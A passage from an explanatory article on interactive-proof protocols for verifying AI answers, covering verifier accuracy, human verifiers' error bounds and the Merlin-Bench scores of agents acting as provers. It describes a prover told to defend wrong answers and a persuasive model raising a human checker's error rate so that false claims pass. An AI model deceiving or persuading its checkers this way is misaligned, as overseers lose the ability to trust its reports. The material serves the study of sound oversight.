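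| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 5% | 46% |

The reported answers were about 30 percentage points more accurate than the rest in the first pair and 35 points in the second. This helps identify which answers to recheck, and the first pair needed only about three model calls per question. But the first pair's verifier accepted about half of the wrong answers, even though the prover was trying to answer correctly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, some weaker pairs' accepted answers were no more accurate than the others, or were less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues do not claim formal soundness or completeness.

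In September the same three researchers added tests with a cheating prover, which they told to defend a wrong answer (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*). The verifier rejected most of these defences, but this again is evidence only about the provers tested.

### A person as the verifier

The main part of Zhang and colleagues' paper concerns a human verifier. The claim being checked is true or false whatever the person thinks, unlike in the protocols of Chen and colleagues, where the human's judgements define what is correct. The verifier may make mistakes while checking the claim. They accept it after enough checks pass, and reject it if one check fails or a fixed number of rounds runs out.

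The guarantee requires two bounds for each round, one on how often a correctly performed check passes a false claim and one on how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If both hold, the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level for every prover, even one that has unlimited computing power and adapts its replies to the questions.

Freivalds' check with a random vector of zeros and ones accepts a wrong matrix product with probability at most 1/2. Suppose the person makes a mistake in at most 2% of checks and the model always answers adequately.

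| Checks required | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 67% |

More checks make it harder to cheat, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Tiredness makes such mistakes more likely. In Zhang and colleagues' matrix example, which uses assumed levels of difficulty, five small checks meet both error targets, but multiplying the matrices by hand with the same total effort does not.

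Small checks do not always save work. In another of their examples, a conference organiser tests the claim that a schedule has no conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements. If the schedule violates one of 20 requirements, each check has a 1/20 chance of finding the violation. If the same requirement can be chosen twice, it takes 59 checks to reduce the chance of missing the violation below 5%, so checking all 20 in order would be quicker.

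The person can also follow up on suspicious replies, as long as the probability that each round uses a random check is fixed beforehand. If that probability is 1/2, each round finds the scheduling conflict with a probability of at least 1/40, however badly the person chooses the other questions. A trained model could also choose those questions, provided that a fixed program still draws the random checks and decides whether to accept.

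The bound on human mistakes is the hardest to justify, because it has to hold whatever the model outputs. If a persuasive model raised the person's error rate from 2% to 30%, the chance of accepting a false claim after five checks could rise from 3.8% to 33%. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which explanations from language models made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Their own simulations involve no people, so they don't measure how often people make mistakes.

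### Agents as provers in sound protocols

In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (November 2026), Shu, Zhao and colleagues test how well current AI agents can play the honest prover. Their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, has 100 tasks. In 36 the agent submits a single certificate, in 40 it takes part in a protocol with several rounds, and in 24 it writes proofs for existing tools such as Lean. The interactive tasks, which include the graph game, sum-check and GKR, all have a soundness error below 1/2²³, or about one in 8.4 million. The agent can write and run code but gets only one attempt and ten minutes.

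| Model | Certificates (36) | Interactive protocols (40) | Existing tools (24) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Every claim in the benchmark is true, so these scores measure how often the agents can prove true claims, not how they would behave as cheating provers. The theorems limit what a cheating prover could achieve, but they don't rule out bugs in the verifiers' code. While building the benchmark, Shu and colleagues submitted some invalid proofs to confirm that the verifiers reject them.

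Agents often failed for mundane reasons. Of Sol's 16 failures on interactive tasks, 7 involved errors such as sending a badly formatted message or losing track of the conversation. Terra had 31 failures, 18 of which involved such errors. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's score on these tasks from 9 to 14. Telling Terra how each problem was built and suggesting a strategy raised the score to 22.

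Experience with the certificate and interactive tasks also helped models use the existing tools. Shu and colleagues had Sol write a study guide based on its attempts at those tasks. On an enlarged set of 48 tasks with existing tools, Terra solved 51% with this guide and 36% with one written without such attempts. The guide changed only the prover, so the verifiers were as sound as before.

Shu and colleagues also propose a test that they have not yet used for scoring. An agent would try to prove a claim in one session and its opposite in another, and would get credit only if the verifiers accepted exactly one. Nobody would need to know the right answer beforehand, because a false claim would almost never pass. The benchmark could then include unsolved problems, such as whether a particular kind of graph with 99 points exists. This scoring would be unreliable with a trained verifier, which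 could accept the false claim and reject the true one.
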